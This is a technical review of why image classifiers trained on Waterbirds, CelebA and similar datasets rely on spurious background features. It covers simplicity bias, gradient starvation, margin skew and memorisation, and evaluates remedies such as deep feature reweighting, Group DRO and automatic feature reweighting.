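A 2020 simulation by Sagawa and colleagues removed class imbalance as a possible cause. They generated 3,000 artificial training examples, split equally between two classes, and varied only the proportion in the majority groups. Error on the worst group rose with that proportion in both small and large models, even though the training objective gave extra weight to the minority groups. The number of minority examples still fell as the majority proportion rose, which could have contributed to the error.

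In the 50% Waterbirds set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, but the background does not predict the class. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, so class imbalance alone can account for at most about 8 points of error there. Class imbalance can do more harm when background and class are correlated, because it makes land a stronger cue than water. Landbirds then outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1 on land, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by about 6 to 1 on water.

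*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes a common correction, class balancing, which multiplies the loss on each minority-class image by the class ratio, here 3.31. With these weights, birds that match their background outweigh those that don't by about 19 to 1 on both land and water. This weakens the land cue and strengthens the water cue, so class balancing should improve accuracy for waterbirds on land and somewhat reduce it for landbirds on water. Within each class, 95% of birds still match their background.

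*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) compares balanced and unbalanced classes directly, but only when refitting the final layer on held-out images. On Waterbirds, refitting with unbalanced classes lowered worst-group accuracy, while balancing the classes worked nearly as well as balancing all four groups. This similarity is expected if the held-out images come from the usual validation set, which already splits each class evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. For full training, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that several ways of balancing the classes left average accuracy almost unchanged on Waterbirds and CelebA, so average accuracy does not show whether class balancing has helped the minority groups.

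The effect of the minority count is less clear. The cut-down set and the set with new backgrounds both have a 50% match, but the second has about ten times as many waterbirds on land and scored only 2.8 points higher. For a pretrained network and an uninformative background, extra minority images seem to help only a little over this range. A large count was also not enough on CelebA. Its smallest group has about 25 times as many training images as the smallest Waterbirds group, but makes up a similar share of its training set (0.9% against 1.2%). Worst-group accuracy under standard ERM was lower on CelebA, at 41.1% against 60.0%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

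Chatterji and colleagues nevertheless proved that the count can limit every training method. They considered two classes that are unequal in training and equally common at test time, and measured a method's excess risk, its error rate above that of the best possible classifier. For any method, there is some allowed pair of class distributions on which the expected excess risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{600}\,\frac{1}{n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

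where $n_{\min}$ is the number of training examples from the rarer class. The number of majority examples doesn't appear. To classify an image, a method has to judge which class is more likely to produce it, and unlimited knowledge of the common class leaves the rare class just as uncertain.

The formula is unsuitable for predicting accuracy on Waterbirds, because with 56 examples it guarantees an excess error of only about 0.04 percentage points, and its proof covers only inputs that consist of a single number. It does show which quantity matters in the worst case. Chatterji and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with one class made rarer. Adding minority images raised accuracy drastically, while adding majority images raised it marginally at best. The test had no spurious background, so its evidence about rare classes applies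 to rare combinations of bird and background only by analogy.

Training ResNet-50 by ERM on larger and smaller versions of Waterbirds, with the 95% match and the class ratio fixed, would isolate the effect of the minority count. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used a similar design on other datasets, varying the number of uncorrelated images in one set of experiments and the total amount of training data in another. However, they oversampled rare combinations when training their standard networks, so the results don't measure plain ERM.

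## Why does training on average loss favour the background?

Training on average loss favours the background for several reasons, and most of the evidence for them comes from models far simpler than ResNet-50. The most basic reason is that a network trained on Waterbirds can remove most of the loss by using the background alone. This is only part of the explanation, because a network that identified every bird correctly could lower the loss further.

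### How much loss the background removes

Consider a predictor that ignores the image and gives every training example a 23.2% chance of being a waterbird, which is the share of waterbirds in the training set. Its average cross-entropy is

$$-0.232 \ln 0.232 - 0.768 \ln 0.768 \approx 0.54$$

nats per image (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy under the natural logarithm). The best predictor that uses only the background gives a waterbird a 1.6% chance on land and an 85.2% chance on water. Its average loss is about 0.17 nats, so the background removes 69% of the loss without any information about the bird.

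Once a network has learned the background, learning to recognise the bird lowers the loss much less than it otherwise would. Suppose the network can identify the bird correctly in 90% of the images of each class, with errors unrelated to the background. Using the bird alone lowers the loss from 0.54 to 0.27 nats. Using the bird as well as the background lowers it from 0.17 to 0.10 nats, a reduction about a quarter as large.

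Most of the loss that the background leaves behind comes from the minority groups:

| Group | Training images | Loss per image (nats) | Share of remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 1.91 | 43% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 4.15 | 29% |

The 240 minority images make up 5% of the training set but 72% of the remaining loss, so learning to recognise the bird would still reduce the loss. The weak incentive to learn the bird explains why a network picks up the background, but not why a ResNet-50 that classifies every training image correctly still depends on it.

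### Simplicity bias

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Simplicity bias is the tendency of this procedure to find simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as simpler than another if a classifier needs fewer linear pieces to separate the classes with it. A classifier needs one piece for a linear feature and four for a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

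They trained small networks on data with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the linear feature among the test examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 five-slab features had no effect on performance, even though networks trained on those features alone reached 100% accuracy.

Average loss can't explain another of their results. They made the linear feature noisy, so that it could correctly classify only 95% of examples, and combined it with 7-slab features that could classify every example correctly. The networks still used the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. Training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks must have fitted many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong in ways that did not generalise.

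Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in ResNet-50 and three other image networks. Each training picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. All four networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

The idea that backgrounds are "simple" in this sense is a hypothesis, and these datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers had used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

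The Waterbirds results of Kirichenko and colleagues also count against the extreme version for a pretrained ResNet-50. Even their network fine-tuned without minority images recognised birds well on grey, which would be impossible if it ignored birds. The similar results when they swapped the roles of bird and background suggest that the background is not much easier to learn. (They separately tested whether networks trained on stacked pictures still encode the half they neglect.)

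A small advantage in ease may be enough, however, when the correlation is strong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$. If the two agree in a share $p$ of the training examples, the weight on the spurious feature initially grows faster when

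$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c.$$

When the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, it has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird for training to favour the background. At 80% it has to be 1.67 times as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed at this threshold.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network predicts well from one feature, it gets less of a training signal for the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It follows from the form of cross-entropy. Write the two labels as $y = \pm 1$ and the network's score as $f$, with positive scores favouring the label $+1$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the score is

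$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}} = 1 - (\text{probability given to the correct label}).$$

An image that the network already classifies confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to further learning.

On Waterbirds, a network that starts by giving each class a 50% chance gets a gradient of 0.5 from every image. Once it has learned to predict from the background alone, each landbird on land contributes 0.016 and each waterbird on water contributes 0.15. If the bird feature is equally strong in every image, the total gradient towards using it falls to about 18% of its initial size, and half of what remains comes from the 240 minority images.

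Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. They considered two features with strengths $s_1 > s_2$ that occur together in the training examples. If $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns from the weak one. The same effect appeared in a small network trained on points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. Moving the classes slightly apart, so that a line could just separate them, made the network use only one. Longer training, weight penalties and a different optimiser did not make it use the other coordinate.

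One test of the mechanism added a penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes. On coloured digits whose usual colours were reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 23.7% under ERM to 68.4% with the penalty. The network still used colour, but it had also learned the shapes.

This experiment supports gradient starvation less strongly than it appears to, because average loss would favour colour here even without starvation. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, while deliberate label errors limited any classifier based on shape to 75% accuracy. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings using the test condition.

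With a ResNet-50 on CelebA, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant had separate settings for blond and dark hair, so part of the gain could have come from shifting the balance between the classes.

### Geometric and statistical skew

The explanations so far depend on the background being easier to learn or the bird being hard to recognise. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked what happens when neither is true. In their "easy-to-learn" tasks, a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the core feature, while the background matches the label only some of the time.

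The simplest such task has one number for the object, equal to the label $y$, and one for the background, equal to $y$ in the majority groups and $-y$ in the minority groups. A linear classifier gives them weights $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$. Its margin on an example is the label times the score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Requiring a margin of at least 1 everywhere gives

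$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} \ge 1.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$, which define the max-margin classifier. Gradient descent on a linear model converges to the direction of these weights if it runs forever, so in this task a classifier should eventually ignore the background, however rare the minority examples are. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why real training differs.

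**Geometric skew** arises because real objects vary. In image data, the norm of the weights needed to classify every training example with a margin of 1 grows with the number of examples, probably because larger sets contain more difficult examples. Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ be the norm needed to fit the whole training set from the object alone, and $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ the norm needed to fit only the minority images. When the minority is small, $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$ is much smaller than $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. A classifier can therefore keep its norm small by using the background for the majority and learning just enough about objects to fit the minority.

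With $r = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a background value of $\pm 1$, they proved that the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower limit on the background weight approaches 1. Changing the background then lowers the margin by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. As the groups become balanced, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit on the weight approaches 0. The lower limit guarantees some reliance on the background only if $r$ is below a quarter. The growth of the norm was observed rather than proved.

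**Statistical skew** comes from stopping after a finite time, and it appears even in the simplest task. Using the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$, which behaves like cross-entropy when predictions are confident, the average loss is

$$p\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}})} + (1-p)\,e^{-(w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}})}.$$

For any given $w_{\text{core}}$, the best background weight is $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 1.47 at a 95% match. Gradient descent moves the background weight towards this value, where it stays, while $w_{\text{core}}$ keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. The background's relative influence therefore shrinks so slowly that halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds with the same logarithmic decay for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and the bounds are larger when the correlation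 is stronger.

A fixed background weight fits the roughly additive class scores that Kirichenko and colleagues found in ResNet-50.

To isolate statistical skew in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so the geometry stays the same. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on small photographs both relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set. This is the cleanest evidence for the separate causes, because both training sets contained the same distinct images. The cue was artificial, a coloured line in the photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to natural backgrounds.

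### Memorising the exceptions

Giving minority images more weight in the loss reverses the effect of duplication but does not change the geometry. Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that such reweighting fails in overparameterised models, which have more than enough capacity to fit every training example.

Their toy model gives each example a core feature, a spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

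$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \quad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \quad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

Here $a$ is the spurious attribute, which equals the label $y$ in the majority groups. The noise features carry no information about the label, but they let a model memorise training examples. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score by about $\alpha\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and hardly affects any other. Raising an example's margin by $m$ in this way therefore adds about $m^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights.

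Every memorised example has a cost in norm, and the max-margin solution has the smallest total. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. One that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise some fixed fraction of all $n$ examples, namely those whose core feature is misleading or too weak. For positive constants $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some model of the first type and every model of the second type satisfy, respectively,

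$$\lVert w_{\text{use-spu}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{use-core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3 n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

If the minority is small enough, a model can fit the training data with smaller weights by using the background. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* proves that worst-group error is then at least two-thirds, while a reweighted model without noise features can stay below a quarter.

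The theorem's conditions are much more extreme than those in Waterbirds. At least 99.95% of examples must belong to the majority groups, compared with 95% in Waterbirds, and the sign of the core feature can match the label for at most 84% of examples. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifies birds on a grey background considerably more accurately than that. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it operates in practice comes from experiments.

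Sagawa and colleagues ran these experiments on CelebA, Waterbirds and simulated data. They used a ten-layer ResNet of varying width for CelebA and a linear classifier for Waterbirds. The linear classifier used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. They reweighted the loss so that every group had equal influence.

| Data | Worst-group accuracy, best small model | Worst-group accuracy, models with no training errors |
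|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Simulation | 71.5% | about 45% |

Average accuracy improved with model size in all three cases. In the simulation, larger models no longer had lower worst-group accuracy once the spurious feature was replaced with noise. Reducing the majority share from 90% to 50% also removed the harm from larger size, and the larger models then had the best worst-group accuracy. Making the spurious feature less informative relative to the core feature reduced the harm and eventually reversed it.

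These results explain why reweighting fails in large models, but they don't show that size causes plain ERM to fail. Plain ERM did badly at every size, with worst-group accuracy below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds. Small models can fail because they don't fit the minority images, and large models because they memorise them.

Subsampling, which discards majority images until the groups are equal in size, worked much better than reweighting in the large models. On CelebA, it gave a large network 84.9% worst-group accuracy using 3.4% of the training images. The best reweighted network, a small one, reached 74.4% using all of them, and the two networks had almost the same average accuracy. The toy model explains the difference. Multiplying an example's loss by a constant does not change the requirement that its margin be at least 1, so reweighting leaves the max-margin solution the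 same. Subsampling removes the requirements for the discarded majority examples, which removes much of the weight norm needed to use the core feature.

### Is a larger network always worse?

How much a larger model harms worst-group accuracy depends on how it is trained. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong weight penalty to the reweighted loss, larger models no longer reached zero training error. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy then seemed to improve with size over the range they tested. On CelebA and the simulated data, a small model was still best with the same penalty.

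None of these experiments used a fine-tuned ResNet-50, and pretraining could change the result. In the simulation, increasing model size stops being harmful when the core feature is informative enough relative to the spurious one. A network that already encodes birds well after ImageNet training may meet that condition. The ImageNet-9 tests of Xiao and colleagues are compatible with this, since pretrained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller background gaps, although accuracy is only a rough stand-in for size. The memorisation account therefore doesn't imply that every larger pretrained network will do worse.

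### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Newer theory shows that a model can use a spurious feature without excess capacity or memorisation. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ERM for linear regression, where a numerical label depends only on the core feature and noise. With enough data and no weight penalty, the model learns no spurious correlation on average, but adding a penalty introduces one.

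A version with a single core and a single spurious feature shows why. Let both have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the label equal the core feature. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weights and unlimited data, the solution is

$$w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the spurious weight is zero. With $\rho = 0.9$, which corresponds to a 95% match between two balanced cues, and $\lambda = 0.1$, the spurious weight is 0.23 and the core weight is 0.73. The penalty applies to squared weights, so splitting the weight between two features that usually match incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

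Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest average test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by average performance therefore means accepting some reliance. The rise is consistent with the ResNet-50 runs on Waterbirds, in which a strong penalty under ERM lowered worst-group accuracy, though a result about linear regression can't predict the size of that fall. In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, adding parameters to a simple non-linear model acts like changing the strength of the penalty, which is another reason not to expect model size to have the same effect everywhere.

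LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer non-linear network through ordinary training on small batches, whereas the proof of gradient starvation by Pezeshki and colleagues treats a network as nearly linear. The label in their data depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input alone is informative. A third input, the spurious feature, usually equals the label.

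One proof covers training in which every batch contains new examples, so memorisation plays no part. In this setting, the spurious feature grows exponentially fast at the start of training. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a large margin, learning slows and the true signal stays suppressed. If the correlation is strong enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, even after training that would have been enough to learn the signal without the spurious feature.

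The 0% result requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Waterbirds, with its 5% minority, is closer to the case of a fixed correlation. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved only that the spurious feature grows early in training. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true signal while retaining the spurious one, and that separate groups of neurons come to represent the two.

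## Does the network learn the object anyway, and is retraining its last layer enough?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that when a ResNet-50 misclassifies waterbirds on land, the error comes mostly from its last layer. They argue that ordinary ERM training produces features that describe the bird well, and that a new last layer can use them.

In their test, even a network trained without minority images recognised the birds on plain grey backgrounds, which supports this account. The evidence is indirect, though, because the original last layer still makes the predictions and may treat a missing cue as evidence for a class. For example, a network that relies on whether a picture contains a handwritten 0 or 1 may treat a blank space as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

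### Decoding the object from the features

Decoding tests the features separately from the last layer. The researcher freezes the trained network, computes the features of new images and fits a new linear classifier to predict the object from those features. The fitting images come equally from every group, so the background does not help predict the object. If the classifier has high worst-group accuracy on test images, the features must encode the object in a form that a linear layer can use.

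Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on Dominoes, a set of pictures made of one small image above another. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom image defines the label and, depending on the version, is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. Shah and colleagues had used pictures of the car and truck kind to show that networks can ignore the vehicles entirely.

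The network was a ResNet-20, which is much smaller than ResNet-50, trained from random starting values. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, as we would expect from Shah and colleagues' results.

At 95% and 99%, however, the decoded accuracy almost matched that of a network trained and tested on the bottom images alone, even for cars and trucks. One contrary picture in a hundred was therefore enough for the network to encode the object. At 100%, decoding still worked well for digits and clothes but failed for cars and trucks.

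High decoded accuracy doesn't prove that the network learned the object during training, because filters learned for one kind of picture often describe another kind fairly well. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer on complete pictures. The earlier layers had not been trained on any bottom images, yet the network reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles.

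At 95% and 99%, decoding beat this control in every version. At 100%, it clearly beat the control only for the 7s and 9s (99% against 92%). For clothes, the two were about equal, so the good result there may not come from learning about clothes at all. For vehicles, they were also about equal, and both were little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who studied only a perfect correlation and only the original last layer. A network can fail to encode a complex object when a much simpler cue always predicts the label. Waterbirds is a far easier case because 5% of its images are from minority groups and the network is pretrained.

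On the coloured digits of ColorMNIST, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 0% at the strongest correlations. Retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4% when colour matched the label in 99.5% of training images, and to 77.3% when it matched in all of them. The retrained layer reached 91.6% at a 95% match, and a network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. The features still encoded the digit's shape at the strongest correlations, but more weakly than at 95%.

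### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns the decoding test into a remedy. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 by ERM on the whole training set, without group labels or extra weights.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the validation images through the feature extractor, store the 2,048 features of each image, and rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
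3. Make a group-balanced set by keeping all the images of the smallest group and drawing an equal number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which for two classes is just a linear last layer with cross-entropy loss, and add an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with fresh random draws and average the ten sets of weights.

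If $h_i$ is the list of rescaled features for image $i$, each fit solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_i \ell(w \cdot h_i + b,\; y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, 2,048 features would offer plenty of accidental ways to separate 532 images. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

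DFR sets $\lambda$ by fitting the last layer on half of the validation set and picking the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. The layer is then refitted on the full validation set. DFR therefore needs group labels for the 1,199 validation images but not for the 4,795 training images.

Averaging the weights of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores, and it makes the result depend less on which images are randomly drawn for each fit. On CelebA, a single fit reached 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%. On Waterbirds, each of the two waterbird groups has 133 validation images, so the ten fits use the same waterbirds and differ only in their landbirds.

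Over five runs, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, but lowered the re-weighted average from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered the average from 95.3% to 91.3%. Some loss of average accuracy is expected, because the spurious feature helps on the majority images that dominate that average.

Worst-group accuracy after DFR depends little on the starting network. Across eight combinations of training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% with ERM, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. The network that began at 24.1% reached 88.0%. Much of the variation in ERM's worst-group accuracy therefore comes from the last layer rather than the features.

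### Better features or better data?

DFR uses several hundred balanced images that ERM never had, and these might improve any network. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by changing either the feature extractor or the images used to fit the last layer:

| Feature extractor | Balanced images for the last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then ERM (standard DFR) | Held out | 92.9% | 88.3% |
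| Pretrained, then ERM | From the training set | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Pretrained, then ERM without minority images | From the training set | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | Held out | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ERM from random starting values | Held out | 53.9% | 85.0% |

ImageNet features alone give 88.7% on Waterbirds, so training on the Waterbirds images adds only about 4 points. DFR's success there is weak evidence that ERM teaches a network bird features when backgrounds are misleading, since the network already had useful ones from ImageNet. CelebA provides better evidence, because training on the faces adds 15 points over ImageNet features, and a network without any pretraining still reaches 85.0%.

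They also fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Training on only a few hundred balanced images therefore works well, but combining them with features from the larger, unbalanced training set works better.

On CelebA, fitting the last layer to images that the extractor had already trained on lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 80.7%. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the minority images out of the extractor's training and then used them to fit the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%. Their explanation is that training distorts the features of the minority images it uses, so that they no longer resemble those of new minority images, as one would expect if the network had memorised the training images. A plot of the Waterbirds features supports this explanation. When the extractor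 had trained on the minority images used for refitting, their features differed clearly from those of minority test images, and when it had not, they matched. Even so, the two worst-group scores on Waterbirds were almost the same (90.2% and 89.9%).

Retraining more of the network did not help. With the same balanced Waterbirds images, retraining the last two layers gave 93.1%, the same as retraining only the last one. Accuracy was 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers and 35.6% after retraining every layer from scratch. The validation set is too small to fit millions of parameters.

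### Retraining on ImageNet-9

Waterbirds has only two classes and two kinds of background. To test a wider range, Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted new last layers for the nine classes of ImageNet-9. They fitted the baseline layer on 45,000 original training photographs. They fitted another on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background is unrelated to the object, and a third on equal numbers of both kinds of image.

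The baseline scored about 92% on objects against plain black and 86% on Mixed-Rand test images. Its features evidently describe the objects well enough to support higher accuracy than the baseline achieves on misleading backgrounds. Retraining the last layer on Mixed-Rand images improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand and on objects pasted over paintings, even though the retraining data contained no painting backgrounds. Including the original photographs in that data preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary images.

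They then replaced the background of each test image with each of seven alternatives, including plain colours and paintings. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the baseline layer, 92.4% with the Mixed-Rand layer and 93.1% with the combined one.

The baseline classifier named the background's class on 14.8% of Mixed-Rand images, and the classifier with the Mixed-Rand layer did so on 11.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues describe these as cases where the prediction matched the background and not the object. That is hard to reconcile with the baseline's 86% accuracy, because practically every error would have to name the background's class. The figures more likely include images whose new background happened to come from the object's own class. If so, a classifier that ignored the background would match it by chance about 11.1% of the time (one in nine), which is very close to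 the retrained layer's 11.2%.

### What Group DRO changes

Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, retrains the entire network. Its high worst-group accuracy could come from better features or from a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two in a 2022 follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. If Group DRO produced better features, its networks should still have higher worst-group accuracy than the others after every network's last layer was retrained.

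| Training of the ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, before and after DFR | CelebA, before and after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69% → 91% | 44% → 89% |
| Group DRO, end of training | 68% → 88% | 66% → 90% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91% → 90% | 91% → 91% |

Before DFR retrained the last layer, Group DRO with early stopping had worst-group accuracy 22 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds and 47 points higher on CelebA. After retraining, ERM was level or slightly ahead on Waterbirds and 2 points behind on CelebA. Across six image and text datasets, no method tested beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points once both had retrained last layers.

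The best Group DRO networks gained nothing from DFR, which suggests that their original last layers were already close to optimal. When Group DRO ran to the end of training on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 91% to 68%, but worst-group accuracy after DFR fell only from 90% to 88%. The network's features therefore still contained the information about the birds, but its original last layer gave that information less weight.

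Similar scores after DFR mean that a linear classifier trained on a balanced set of images can make about equally good predictions from each set of features, though the features themselves may differ. The scores were not limited by a ceiling on the test at 91%, because stronger networks scored well above that on the same dataset.

Izmailov and colleagues found that changing the base network made more difference than changing the training method. They tried 78 combinations of network design and pretraining on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with average accuracy before it. On Waterbirds, each extra point of average accuracy was associated with about 3.9 more points of worst-group accuracy after retraining. The best base network was ConvNeXt Large, a more recent and much larger convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet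 with about 22,000 classes. Its worst-group accuracy after DFR was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

Here too, results on Waterbirds may reflect the pretraining more than anything the networks learned from the dataset. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in the larger ImageNet. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on the larger ImageNet reached 94.0% with a new last layer and features never trained on Waterbirds images, and 94.3% when its features were trained on them. Izmailov and colleagues themselves advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

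### Automatic feature reweighting

DFR requires a background label for every image in the balanced set. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) replaced those labels with the ERM network's errors. A network may classify all its training images correctly, but it is much less accurate on unseen images from the minority groups than on those from the majority groups.

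Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) divides the training set at random, trains the network by ERM on 80% of it and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class of held-out image $i$. The image's weight is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}},$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in class $y$, and $\gamma \ge 0$ controls how strongly errors count. AFR then minimises

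$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \lambda \lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the new last-layer parameters and $\hat\phi$ for the old ones. The penalty keeps the new layer near the old one, which limits overfitting and protects accuracy on the majority groups.

With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image whose correct class was predicted with 10% probability receives about 50 times the weight of one from the same class predicted with 99% probability. On Waterbirds, this setting raised the minority groups' combined share of the weight from about 5% to 46%. Setting $\gamma = 0$ balances only the classes, and that alone improved considerably on ERM.

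Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds score is remarkable given how few images it depends on. A random fifth of the training set contains about 37 landbirds on water and 11 waterbirds on land, so fewer than 50 photographs receive nearly half of the weight.

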